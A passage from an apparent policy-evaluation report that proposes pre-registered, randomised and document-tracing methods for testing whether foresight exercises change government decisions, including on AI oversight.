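An evaluator could deal with many of these problems by starting before the exercise. Each policy team would write down what it intends to do, how much it expects to spend and which options it has rejected. An outsider would keep the dated record. If a team later dropped a bad idea, the record would show that the team had planned to pursue it.

The evaluator would then choose half of the teams at random to do the exercise immediately. The others would hold an ordinary planning session of the same length and do the exercise a year later. Just before that second round, reviewers who didn't know which teams had done the exercise would compare every team's decisions with its original intentions. Teams that work closely together should be in the same group, so that ideas from the exercise don't spread to the comparison group.

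If 20 percent of teams would change a major decision within a year without the exercise, and 40 percent would with it, an evaluator would need about 82 teams in each group, or 164 in total, to reliably detect the difference. Few governments have that many teams working on AI, so the evaluator would have to include teams that work on other subjects or recruit from several countries.

An evaluator with only one team to study can still trace a decision through its dated drafts and meeting minutes. The most useful evidence is whatever would be unlikely to appear if the exercise had made no difference.

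| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the workshop changed the policy | Chance of seeing it if it didn't | Updated chance that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials say the workshop was useful | 90 percent | 70 percent | 36 percent |
| A new measure first appears in the workshop's minutes, then in the next draft | 60 percent | 5 percent | 84 percent |

Polite participants often praise a workshop whether or not it changed a decision, so their praise is very weak evidence that it did. The drafts are much stronger evidence, but the evaluator should still check whether the measure came from somewhere else, such as a minister's speech the same week.

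Finding out whether the changed decisions were better takes longer. Before the exercise, reviewers could agree on a result to check several years later, such as whether audits of AI developers were running before AI reached a specified capability. At that point, they could use Quist's approach of interviewing the people involved and recording outside events that helped or hindered them. They should also interview organisations that took no part. In the Dutch food case, for example, foreign companies that had never heard of the project could have explained why they were investing in meat alternatives.

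As an easier first step, the Government Office for Science could keep the pre-session draft of each policy it helps a department test against its 2026 scenarios, then ask for the version that ministers approve.
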